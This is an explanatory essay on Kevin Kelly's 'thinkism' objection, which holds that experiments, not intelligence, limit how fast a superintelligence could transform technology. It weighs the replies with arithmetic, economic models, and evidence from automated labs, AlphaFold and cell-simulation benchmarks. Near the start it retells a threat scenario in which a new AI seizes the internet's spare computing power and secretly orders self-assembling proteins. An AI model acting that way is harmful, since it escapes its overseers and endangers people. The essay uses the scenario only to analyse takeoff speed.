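# Can parallel experiments and simulation answer Kevin Kelly's "thinkism" objection?

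## Kelly's argument and the reply to it

Thinkism is Kevin Kelly's word for the belief that intelligence alone, without experiments, can solve problems. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, introduced it in *Thinkism* (2008), a short essay on his blog The Technium objecting to the idea of the Singularity. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI systems smarter than people design still smarter ones, and technology then changes too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Its best-known advocates are the novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Kelly writes that they expect it by 2045 at the latest.

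The objection affects how much warning the world would get. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI within days, months or a few years. If discovery has to wait for experiments that take months, a fast takeoff looks harder, and so does the burst of new technology that many people expect to come with it. Kelly's critics answer that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would experiment differently from people. It could run many experiments at once, make them smaller, choose them better, and do some of the work in simulation.

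### The 2008 essay

Kelly grants that nothing in the universe or in the human mind seems to rule out a machine as smart as a person, and that probably nothing rules out a smarter one, which could well exist by 2045. His essay is about what such a machine could do. He supposes that one appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" would happen the next day.

He sets this against a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. In the scenario the new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves protein folding for artificial proteins, which means working out what shape a given chain of amino acids will take. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides. Two days later FedEx delivers a set of proteins which, once mixed, assemble themselves into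 a device that responds to sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology. (The folding step sounds less fanciful now: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, remarks in a passage quoted in *Contra EY* that doubts about it grew rarer after the AI system AlphaFold 2.)

Even this scenario is not pure thought, since the AI waits two days for the post. But the proteins work the first time, so nobody has to find out why they clumped together, redesign them and order another batch.

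Kelly argues that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He says nobody can learn how a cell ages just by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the answer isn't in the papers and someone has to take more measurements. He makes the same point about working nuclear fusion. He also argues that experiments on living things take calendar time (time as it passes in the world), because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace however fast or clever the experimenter is. He puts the waiting time of such an experiment (the time it takes to give its result) at years, months or at the very least days.

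Kelly's physics example differs from his cell example, though he doesn't say so, and it is easier for his critics to answer. He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. But a collision is over almost at once. The slow part is building the collider, which takes money, labour and engineering, and a superintelligence might plausibly speed up all of those.

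Kelly also anticipates the reply that we could simulate the cell and run the simulation fast. He agrees that people will build such simulations, but someone has to check them against measurements of the real system, which can be collected only as fast as that system runs. A model might take one second to predict what a drug does to a mouse over two years, but checking the prediction would still take two years with a real mouse.

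### Two claims of different strength

Kelly draws a weak and a strong conclusion from this. The weak one is that discoveries will not come in the "minute, hour, day or year" in which a smarter-than-human AI appears. That is compatible with rapid progress, and Kelly says he hopes AI will speed up discovery significantly. The strong one, which opens and closes the essay, is that readers don't have to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, because it will always be near but never arrive.

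The weak claim is very hard to deny, but the strong one doesn't follow from it. Suppose a world-changing technology needs twenty experiments in strict order, each with a six-month wait. The waiting would take ten years, which isn't instant, but a forty-year-old reader would be only fifty at the end of it. Kelly also concedes that AI could speed up science, though he doesn't say by how much. If it made science ten times faster, a century of progress at the old rate would fit into a decade.

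To reach the strong claim, Kelly would need the premise that the total waiting time for experiments that must be done in sequence is longer than a lifetime. The closest he comes is a remark that immortality will take many generations of experiments on living organisms. That may well be true, but immortality is one extremely hard goal, and the world could change beyond recognition without anyone reaching it.

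The gap closes if "the Singularity" simply means the two-day scenario, because the weak claim does rule that out, and Kelly does aim much of his criticism at an "instant" Singularity. But then his advice to relax applies only to the two-day version, not the ten-year one. The weak claim is mainly a problem for Kurzweil, whom Kelly describes as taking 250 pills a day in order to live to 97, when a superintelligence would cure death in the few years he had left. A ten-year delay would probably be fatal for a man of that age, but it would still leave a civilisation little time to prepare.

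### The 2013 reply

Michael Anissimov's *Think Twice* (2013) responds to Kelly nearly point by point, but the two are partly arguing about different scenarios. Kelly attacks the idea of a Singularity that takes days, while Anissimov defends a looser version in which indefinite lifespans and an end to scarcity arrive within years, or possibly months.

Anissimov splits the dispute into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can go faster than people are used to. On the first question, he gives cases in which people had what they needed for an advance but didn't make it. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about thirty bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody built anything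 comparably intricate for another 1,400 years. He also cites a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in an image of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. He suggests that a higher intelligence could perhaps learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

The historical cases do show that people have gone centuries without drawing inferences that were available to them. The Napoleon study is weaker support than it looks, because 168 bits were enough only for respondents who had already seen thousands of faces and many portraits of Napoleon. The study shows how little new data people need to recognise something familiar, so it is weak evidence about an unfamiliar problem such as how a cell ages.

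On the second question Anissimov proposes four ways to speed up experiments.

- **Run them faster.** Chemists might build networks of reactions that mimic a cell's processes but run more quickly. Shrinking the apparatus helps too. Instead of dropping weights from the Tower of Pisa, drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber.
- **Run them more efficiently.** With better sensors, ten cells could yield what now takes a million.
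- **Run them in parallel.** Parallel experiments run at the same time, so none can use another's result. Anissimov's example is a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds per cycle, using 23 nanolitres of each, and he imagines warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of tests at once.
- **Choose them better**, so that fewer are necessary.

These proposals address different difficulties. The screening robot delivers 1,536 results where a person at a bench might get one, but the wait is just as long. This helps a lot when the experimenter already knows which 1,536 things to try, but less when the experiments are sequential, with each chosen in light of earlier results. Miniaturisation is also limited. A grain of diamond falls a short distance in less time than a cannonball falls a long one, but a cell is already small, and putting it in a smaller drop of liquid does not make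 it age faster. Only the first proposal directly addresses Kelly's claim about metabolism, and it amounts to a simulation made of chemicals, which would need validation like any other simulation.

Anissimov cites the Second World War as a precedent. By his count, it produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. He guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war, but admits the figure is subjective. He argues that an AI could reproduce the causes of that speedup by spending heavily on research, making thousands or millions of copies of itself and never getting tired. If his estimate is right, it is consistent with Kelly's weak claim and counts only against the strong one.

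Anissimov also expects a superintelligence with enormous computers to simulate large systems in detail, extract rules of thumb from the results, and then use those rules instead of the full simulation. He concedes Kelly's point that physical experiments will still have to verify the models. Once experiments have verified part of a model, the AI can run that part at millions of times real speed, much as engineers design a large bridge from known laws without building trial bridges first.

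That is a sensible position, but it's hard to square with another line in the same essay, where Anissimov suggests that a superintelligence's calendar might run in microseconds instead of months. Microseconds may be the right unit for its thoughts, but not for experiments that depend on slow physical processes. He imagines a mind ten million times faster than a human one, which would experience the equivalent of all the time since the founding of Rome in about two hours. A cell culture that takes a week would still take a week, which that mind would experience as about 190,000 years. Anissimov also compares human calendar time to "squirrel time", which has no bearing on human projects. That is fair for most projects, but a zoologist studying how long squirrels live has to wait for them to live out their lives.

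He is more cautious about immortality itself than his tone suggests. He says nobody knows whether achieving it would be hard for a superintelligence, and he gives ten per cent as an example of a tentative starting probability.

### Later and more careful replies

Later writers leave out the claim about microseconds. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, grants that experiments might be a limiting factor in its answer to *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, then sets conditions on the usual remedies. Simulation can replace an experiment when the result doesn't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or would take too much computation. Parallel experiments help when choosing them doesn't require the results of a long chain of earlier ones. Anissimov's argument about warehouses omits this second condition.

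The same answer includes an idea that weakens Kelly's strong claim more than extra robots do. An AI that develops theory very quickly could survey many possible technologies and pursue whichever needs the least experimentation, even if people would never have picked it. Kelly's examples (ageing, cancer, fusion) are goals that humans care about, and some of them may be among the slowest to test. An AI need not start with these goals unless it has been given one of them, such as curing cancer, as its task.

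Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the longest list of remedies, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. They start with an analogy Kelly could have used. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip gets only two and a half times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept that waiting for results would likewise become the key bottleneck for minds that think thousands of times faster than ours, but they argue that such minds would work on reducing it.

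Two of their remedies remove the need for a test. Sometimes the AI can find the answer by thinking more about earlier observations, and sometimes it can take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true. Other remedies shorten the wait, either with a quicker test of similar reliability or with new equipment. They imagine asking a laboratory for one bacterium whose genes encode every drug on the AI's list, instead of ordering each drug separately. The remaining two get more out of the same wait, either by running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel that together give a reliable answer, or by running several complicated tests at once on the same system and having the AI untangle the data afterwards. People already behave a little like this when experiments are expensive. Engineers test software constantly because a test costs almost nothing, while the designers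 of a space probe fit in as many instruments as it will hold.

They give little evidence to support their list. They cite the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take fifteen years but finished two years early, with most of the mapping done in the final two years. The project shows that people can find and ease a bottleneck, but it saved about 13 per cent of the planned calendar time because the better methods took most of the project to arrive. A superintelligence might have had those methods sooner, but we can't infer from the project how much sooner.

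Yudkowsky and Soares's other case is Einstein. The 1919 eclipse tested general relativity on new data, after a wait that they put at eight years (four is nearer, since the theory was finished in 1915). They argue that careful thinkers didn't need the eclipse, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. This is a good example of old data settling a new question, but it is close to the best possible case, because the theory was compact and very precise measurements already existed. Kelly's complaint about ageing was that the measurements don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude only that the need for experiments is probably a much weaker constraint than it seems, and they don't say how much weaker.

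### Whether Kelly has changed the argument

The post on Kelly's site was last modified in November 2025, but its argument is still the one from September 2008. Kelly's Substack newsletter carries the same text. A reader commenting there makes the simulation reply using the newer term "digital twins", which are detailed computer models of real systems. The reader says that scientists increasingly work with these models and that experimenting on one is thinking, but adds that this won't cover everything.

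Kelly reworked the argument in a longer essay for *Wired*, *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), which is also on The Technium. In 2008 he had hoped that AI would significantly accelerate discovery, and in this essay he calls it certain. He adds the objection that simulations run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body, he argues, would run slower than the body. That is probably right, but it matters less than he suggests, because a simulation only has to include whatever affects the answer. A bridge engineer, for example, leaves out nearly everything about the steel. For a cell, nobody yet knows what is safe to leave out, and finding out takes experiments. Kelly accepts that simplified models help to pick out the most promising paths.

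In the 2017 essay, Kelly also extends his thinkism objection to AI research. He argues that thinking hard about intelligence won't by itself produce a smarter AI, because that also takes data, experiments and trial and error. This goes further than the cancer and collider examples, because these requirements would slow the takeoff itself as well as whatever the AI did afterwards. Kelly also softens his strong claim, now calling a Singularity "highly unlikely" but with a probability above zero, and says he could be wrong.

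Kelly still emphasizes experiment in his recent writing. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), he describes AI as a new scientific instrument, comparable to the microscope, and expects that understanding intelligence will require building things, pursuing many foolish ideas and being patient. He adds that researchers can open up and modify artificial minds in ways they never could with brains, and can run endless experiments on them. This somewhat supports his critics, since experiments on an artificial mind don't have to wait for a slow metabolism.

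Kelly told the writer Nils Gilman that people can recognise a Singularity only in retrospect, as with the invention of language, and that this one will always seem about to happen (Gilman 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*). Kelly's 2008 essay ended with much the same point. This argument is separate from the one about cells and colliders, and it gives no reason to relax, because a change that people can recognise only afterwards could still arrive within ten years.

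## How much time parallel and better-chosen experiments can save

Neither side of the dispute puts a number on the delay, but some simple arithmetic helps to narrow it down.

Suppose a hypothetical project lasts ten years, with six years of thinking and four of waiting for results. If the researchers think 1,000 times faster, the six years shrink to about two days, but the four years remain. The project is only about 2.5 times faster, and thinking a million times faster would hardly improve on that. If the researchers also cut the waiting tenfold, the project takes about five months, which is about 25 times faster than the original.

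The general rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe how much extra processors speed up a program. If a fraction p of the work goes N times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

However large N gets, S stays below 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 when p is 0.6. This ceiling depends only on how the time is split between thinking and waiting. It would be 10 if waiting took one year of the ten, and about 1.1 if it took nine. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives a low-end example in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a project. Doing both 100 times faster would then save less than 5 per cent of the project's time. The formula applies only if thinking and waiting don't overlap. Researchers who already do much of their thinking while they wait would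 gain even less.

### Spending more on the slow steps

Amdahl's law holds the slow part fixed, but a laboratory whose thinking has become almost free can spend the savings on its slow steps. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much this would help. He treats research as a set of tasks and makes the rate of progress proportional to

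[average of r^θ]^(1/θ),

where r is the output of each task and θ (theta) sets how badly a weak task holds back the others. At θ = 1 this is an ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task can make up for stagnation elsewhere. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the kind of averaging behind Amdahl's law. With two equally weighted tasks, making one infinitely productive then only doubles the total.

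In Jones's main example, θ is −1 and a third of the research budget goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If those inputs become infinitely productive, research goes 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, from removing a third of the work, but moving the freed third of the budget to the remaining tasks makes them 1.5 times faster as well. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest need things like telescopes and buildings, the maximum speedup falls to a factor of 1.44.

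AI matters far more in this model when it also takes over tasks that people do now. If machines are infinitely productive, the maximum acceleration is fourfold when they take over a quarter of the human tasks and 225-fold when they take over nine tenths. A tenfold acceleration requires them to take over roughly half, however capable they are. The 225-fold figure is very generous, since it assumes that microscopes and particle accelerators are infinitely productive too.

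The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ in hundreds of fields and found a median of about −1, though that study varied the people on a team, not the machines. He also notes that in economics, his own field, a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

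The important assumption for Kelly's objection is that money can speed up every task. This is reasonable for a collider, which more engineers might finish sooner, but spending more does not make a mouse age faster. In aging experiments, the second factor of 1.5 therefore disappears and Amdahl's law applies unchanged.

### Four experimental problems

How much time parallel experiments can save depends on how much each experiment relies on the results of the others. The table compares running one experiment per round with running 1,000.

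| Problem | Rounds, one experiment each | Rounds, 1,000 experiments each | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen a million independent candidates | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| Find a threshold among a million ordered settings | 20 | 2 | 10 times |
| Complete one study that must run for two years | 1 | 1 | none |
| Follow ten dependent steps with ten possible outcomes each | 10 | 4 | 2.5 times |

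**Independent candidates.** Suppose a chemist has a million compounds to test and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time would take about 19,000 years. Running 1,000 tests at once would take 19 years, and running a million at once would take a week. Anissimov's warehouses of robots would solve this problem, and adding more simultaneous tests would keep saving time until every candidate had its own.

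Now suppose the million possibilities are ordered, like doses of a drug, and the goal is to find the threshold where an effect begins. One test in the middle rules out half of them, so 20 rounds of one test each are enough (2^20 is 1,048,576). A round of k evenly spaced tests cuts the range into k + 1 pieces and rules out all but one, so searching N possibilities takes about log N / log(k + 1) rounds, rounded up. With 100 tests per round the search takes three rounds, and with 1,000 it takes two. Finishing in one round would take nearly a million tests. The first extra tests save a lot of time and later ones save very little, because one test per round already finds the threshold in 20 rounds.

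A study of what a treatment does over two years takes two years, even if a thousand copies run at once. The copies can make the answer more precise or test a thousand treatments instead of one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper about people working with AI agents, similarly uses Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law, to explain that extra workers can do more in the same time even when they don't finish a fixed job sooner.

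**Dependent steps.** In the last problem, each of ten steps has ten possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. Doing the steps in order takes ten experiments and ten rounds. Finishing in a single round requires running the first experiment, all ten versions of the second, all hundred versions of the third, and so on, for a total of 1,111,111,111 experiments. Covering two steps per round takes 11 experiments each time, so the work is done in five rounds with 55 experiments.

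A superintelligence could do better than this by predicting the outcome of each step, running the whole predicted chain at once, and starting again from wherever a prediction failed. On average, it would need 1.9 rounds and about 15 experiments if it guessed right nine times in ten, but 9.1 rounds if it guessed at random. So prediction can save more time here than a million robots, but only when the outcomes are fairly predictable, and we learn the least from those experiments.

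Branching in advance also requires the experimenter to list the possible outcomes and know what to do after each. That is easy when there are only two. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how engineers gave GPS satellites one clock that allowed for Einstein's theory and another that didn't, so that the satellites would work either way. But nobody in 1927 could have planned follow-up experiments on the mould that would contaminate Alexander Fleming's bacteria a year later. Sometimes the next experiment also needs the physical product of the last one. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory that has to build and test each improvement before making the next. Some computations also have to be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) includes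 some physical systems among the inherently serial problems, for which extra parallel processors can't replace sequential steps.

### When parallel tests are worth the money

Economists and management researchers have studied this trade-off since the early Cold War, mostly with human engineers in mind. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through an example from a 1961 paper by the economist Richard Nelson, which shows both the appeal and the limit of parallel work. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a good design, which then needs another $50 million and 20 months. If no prototype produces a good design, the fighter needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is 58 months and $90 million. With two in parallel, it falls to 50.8 months and $88 million.

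Scherer points out that Nelson left out the sequential option. If the air force builds up to three prototypes one after another, stopping at the first good one, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Parallel prototypes can't get the fighter finished in less than 40 months, however many are built, because even a good design needs 20 months for the prototype and 20 more for development. Ten prototypes would bring the expected time to 40.2 months, at a cost of about $150 million. They remove only the expected delay from bad luck, which was 18 months.

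Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier version of the work, that parallel development is most worthwhile when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach will work, and prototypes are cheap next to the whole system. The atomic bomb fits the first two conditions very well. According to Scherer, the American authorities began with five ways of making the bomb's nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The centrifuge, one of the two that looked best in December 1941, proved unworkable at the time. Pursuing several approaches at once may partly explain the wartime speedup that Anissimov cites, and an AI with enough money could do the same.

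*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) gives a formula for how many tests to run in parallel. It assumes that one of N candidates is the best, that each test costs c, and that each round of waiting costs d. The cheapest plan tests the candidates in roughly √(2cN/d) batches, starting with the likeliest. With 1,000 equally likely candidates and a delay as costly as 20 tests, that means about nine batches. Once a round's delay costs as much as testing every candidate, it is best to test them all at once. An AI that experienced a week as thousands of years might well consider delay that costly. But the formula covers only problems like the million-compound one, in which a failed test rules out one candidate and gives no other information about what to try next.

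The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. In a 1999 draft, Loch and colleagues argued that noisy results favour parallel testing because the experimenter learns less from each result. The abstract of the published version says the opposite, so neither conclusion seems very reliable.

### Choosing more informative experiments

The number of possible results limits Anissimov's idea that ten experiments could do the work of a thousand. Ten yes/no experiments have 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of results, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 hypotheses. That is enough to replace a thousand tests that each ruled out one hypothesis, provided that a single experiment can test half the hypotheses at once. Ten experiments could replace a thousand well-chosen tests only if each gave a hundred times as much information, which requires richer measurements, or if the experimenter already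 knew enough to need less information.

Researchers usually compare possible experiments by expected information gain, the average amount by which a result will reduce their uncertainty. Suppose exactly one of eight genes causes a disease in a cell, and each is equally likely to be the cause. Identifying it takes three yes/no answers, so the uncertainty is three bits.

- Switching off one gene has a one-in-eight chance of settling the matter. Otherwise seven genes remain, or 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty left is 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits.
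- Switching off four genes together leaves four candidates whatever happens, or two bits. The expected gain is one bit, the most that any yes/no test can give.

Prior knowledge changes the calculation. If earlier work makes one gene 50 per cent likely, with the other seven sharing the rest equally, the uncertainty starts at 2.4 bits, and switching off that gene alone now gains one bit of information.

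But learning more from each test doesn't necessarily save calendar time. Halving the candidates three times takes three rounds if each group depends on the last result, while switching off all eight genes separately, in eight dishes, takes one. Another design needs only three tests and one round. Each gene gets a three-digit binary number from 0 to 7, and each test covers a different digit, switching off every gene that has a 1 there. The tests can run together, and their results give the number of the gene responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares's combined tests would work in much this way. This design takes much less laboratory work than testing the genes separately, but it is no faster. It also fails if switching off four genes at once kills the cell or if the disease depends on two of the genes.

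Richer measurements can make a much bigger difference. Loch and colleagues repeat an example that the social scientist Herbert Simon took from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar working blindly should expect to try about half of the 100^10 combinations. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only 500 tries on average. The improvement comes from getting a separate result for each dial, not from a cleverer burglar. In biology, the equivalent would be a sensor that shows which part of a failed treatment went wrong. Someone has to invent and build that sensor first, and this may be where a superintelligence would help most.

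### Einstein and the webcam

How much could a superintelligence learn from data it already has? Yudkowsky and Soares admire Einstein for working out relativity from so little data. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky made the much stronger claim that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

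A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputes this. He accepts that three frames could reveal a good deal, including that solid objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate. But the frames don't show that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side accelerate towards the ground but not visibly towards each other. If they each weigh 100 grams and hang half a metre apart, their mutual attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, which would make the effect even harder to see.) A light breeze pushes on the apples billions of times harder than they pull on each other. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a very delicate balance inside a draught-proof case to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

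Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. Mercury's orbit differs from Newton's prediction by only about a hundredth of a degree per century, and astronomers needed long and precise observation to find the difference. At the end, titotal reveals that his pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics made by software that contains neither theory, so a reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

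Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's sentence if it is read literally, because he said only that the reasoner would consider the theory, and titotal admits that a mind could come up with the equations by playing with mathematics. But thinking of a theory is the part that needs no experiment. A webcam frame contains millions of bits, but hardly any of them bear on which theory of gravity is true, so the expected information gain on that question is close to zero however well the viewer reasons.

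Einstein's case is different because he started with centuries of other people's astronomy and Bernhard Riemann's geometry. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another reply to the webcam claim, makes the general point that a mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. A real AI could reuse a great deal, starting with physics textbooks, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than his imaginary one.

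### Speed against numbers

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), published five years after the webcam story, is much more cautious about what fast thinking can do. Yudkowsky describes time as the ability for events to happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He notes that Intel didn't hire twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast, presumably because the most valuable discoveries had to build on earlier ones.

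Yudkowsky also thinks science has gained far less from adding scientists than from adding decades. If that is because discoveries must come in order, copying an AI a million times would be disappointing too. He suspects human institutions are mostly to blame, and that a single AI spread over more hardware wouldn't have the same problem. He admits the sociology of science isn't his field, and he supports the claim mainly with his impression of how fast science has moved.

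Yudkowsky says that doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts would only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He therefore expects a rational AI to put its resources into faster instruments, but concedes that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm. He compares the delay to one in the first nuclear reactor, where about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. The chain reaction needed those neutrons to keep growing, so it doubled every two minutes. With the same growth per generation and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, a few slow steps could set the pace of a takeoff if nothing can go ahead without them.

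He expects the delay to look short from outside because the modern world already has protein synthesis, extremely fast cameras and huge stores of data, but he doesn't estimate how short. His best evidence that instruments rarely hold research back is that most laboratories close at night, which would make no sense if equipment were the bottleneck. That argument applies to laboratories whose machines sit idle overnight, but in a cell biology laboratory the incubators stay on and the cells grow at the same rate whether or not anyone is there.

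## What laboratories, simulations and clinical trials show

### An automated laboratory

Waiting for cells to grow can be a small part of a biology project, even if they grow at a fixed rate. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked the model to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria.

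Smith, Wong and colleagues describe an autonomous lab in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and software rejected any that the robots couldn't make. The robots made the rest and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each one produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. The lab tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

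Each of the 36,000 mixtures usually spent 20 hours in an incubator, so testing them one at a time would have taken about 82 years. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to only five days. Nobody would test the mixtures one by one, but the saving is large even compared with a normal laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens.

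The project still took six months, so the unavoidable waiting was only about 3 per cent of it. The robots had to put hundreds of plates through a limited number of machines, and people had to fix problems. In the first round, copies of the same mixture gave very different results, so Ginkgo's staff reformulated some of the ingredients and tested them by hand. Later they bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, changed the DNA and improved the bacterial extract. The last three rounds took two months, half as long as the first three.

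This is good evidence for Kelly's critics, because better robots and fewer mistakes could plausibly have cut the six months to a few weeks. But the team had picked a quick experiment. If each round had been a two-year mouse study, six rounds would have taken twelve years.

It is harder to say how much GPT-5's intelligence contributed. Before the fourth round, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The better DNA and extract arrived in the same round, so nobody can tell which change caused the sharp fall in costs that followed. Smith and colleagues also didn't report a comparison with human experts or a simpler search program using the same robots. *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, the investment firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, credits experiments running 24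 hours a day and data shared across a hundred parallel hypotheses, rather than superior intelligence. If so, the result supports Anissimov's case for parallel experiments more than his case for better-chosen ones.

The gain may also be narrow. When the team used one of the improved mixtures to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six.

Automated laboratories can also produce wrong results quickly. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) lists the A-Lab in Berkeley among the field's self-driving laboratories. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They argued that the automated analysis had often mistaken disordered versions of known compounds for new ones. The A-Lab team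 defended its work but accepted that a person could have analysed the samples more carefully.

A more recent system caught a similar mistake itself, but correcting it took another round. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a test at Google in which an AI agent found what appeared to be a better molecule for binding the protein myoglobin. Control experiments showed that the molecule wasn't really recognising its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

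Most of this automation covers fairly simple laboratory work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Animal experiments also involve the longest waits.

### Protein structures and cell responses

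AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the best example of a simulation replacing experiments. Measuring the shape of one protein can take months or years, while AlphaFold often predicts it in minutes. In a 2020 blind test, AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and most of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. By 2022, DeepMind had released more than 200 million predicted shapes.

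AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures, which researchers had been collecting in a public database since 1971. Kelly can fairly say that five decades of experiments came first, but his critics can reply that those experiments then made a thousand times as many predictions possible almost at once.

A better learner might have needed fewer measurements. OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2, still worked surprisingly well when its developers limited the size and variety of its training set. This supports Anissimov's view that people could learn more from the data they have. However, the OpenFold team started with a working design, which DeepMind had developed using the full database.

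AlphaFold also predicts less than an engineer of new proteins would want to know. *Contra EY* objects that AlphaFold 2 gives a single stable shape for a protein that may move and change, and leaves out the other molecules attached to it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how many proteins and other molecules fit together, so the second objection is now weaker. Neither version can predict everything a new protein will do inside a living cell.

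Simulating the cell itself has gone much less well. Researchers can switch a gene on or off and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes the hope that a model trained on such experiments could test millions of genetic changes on a computer, without slow and costly laboratory work.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. One test used data from an experiment that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The simple rule added the separate effects of the two genes. If activating one gene raised a third gene's activity by two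 units on a logarithmic scale and activating the other raised it by three, the rule predicted a rise of five. Every deep-learning model made larger errors than this rule.

Adding two genes' separate effects can't predict their combined effect when the genes interact, so a good simulation would be most useful for these cases. The researchers found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible ones. None of the models was better at identifying them than a rule that always predicted no change.

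The models also failed to consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average response across the training data, on single genes whose effects they had never seen. Another linear model, which had learned from the effects of altering genes in a different type of cell, consistently did best. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped very little. That fits Kelly's complaint that the answers aren't in the existing data, because predictions improved with more experiments in which somebody had changed a gene. The comparison used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code.

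The results from 2026 are mixed. The Arc Institute's State model, published in *Cell* that year, was trained on data from more than 100 million cells that researchers had altered or treated. A 2025 preprint reported that it was over 30 per cent better than earlier methods at telling the effects of different treatments apart on several large datasets. But *VCBench* (2026), a benchmark of cell-response models, found that the effects of altering two genes together were still very difficult to predict. Each model's list of the 50 genes likely to change most included, on average, fewer than ten of the 50 that actually did, even when both altered genes had appeared in its training data. In another test, two models got the direction of change right about 81 per cent of the time but predicted changes less than a third as large as the real ones.

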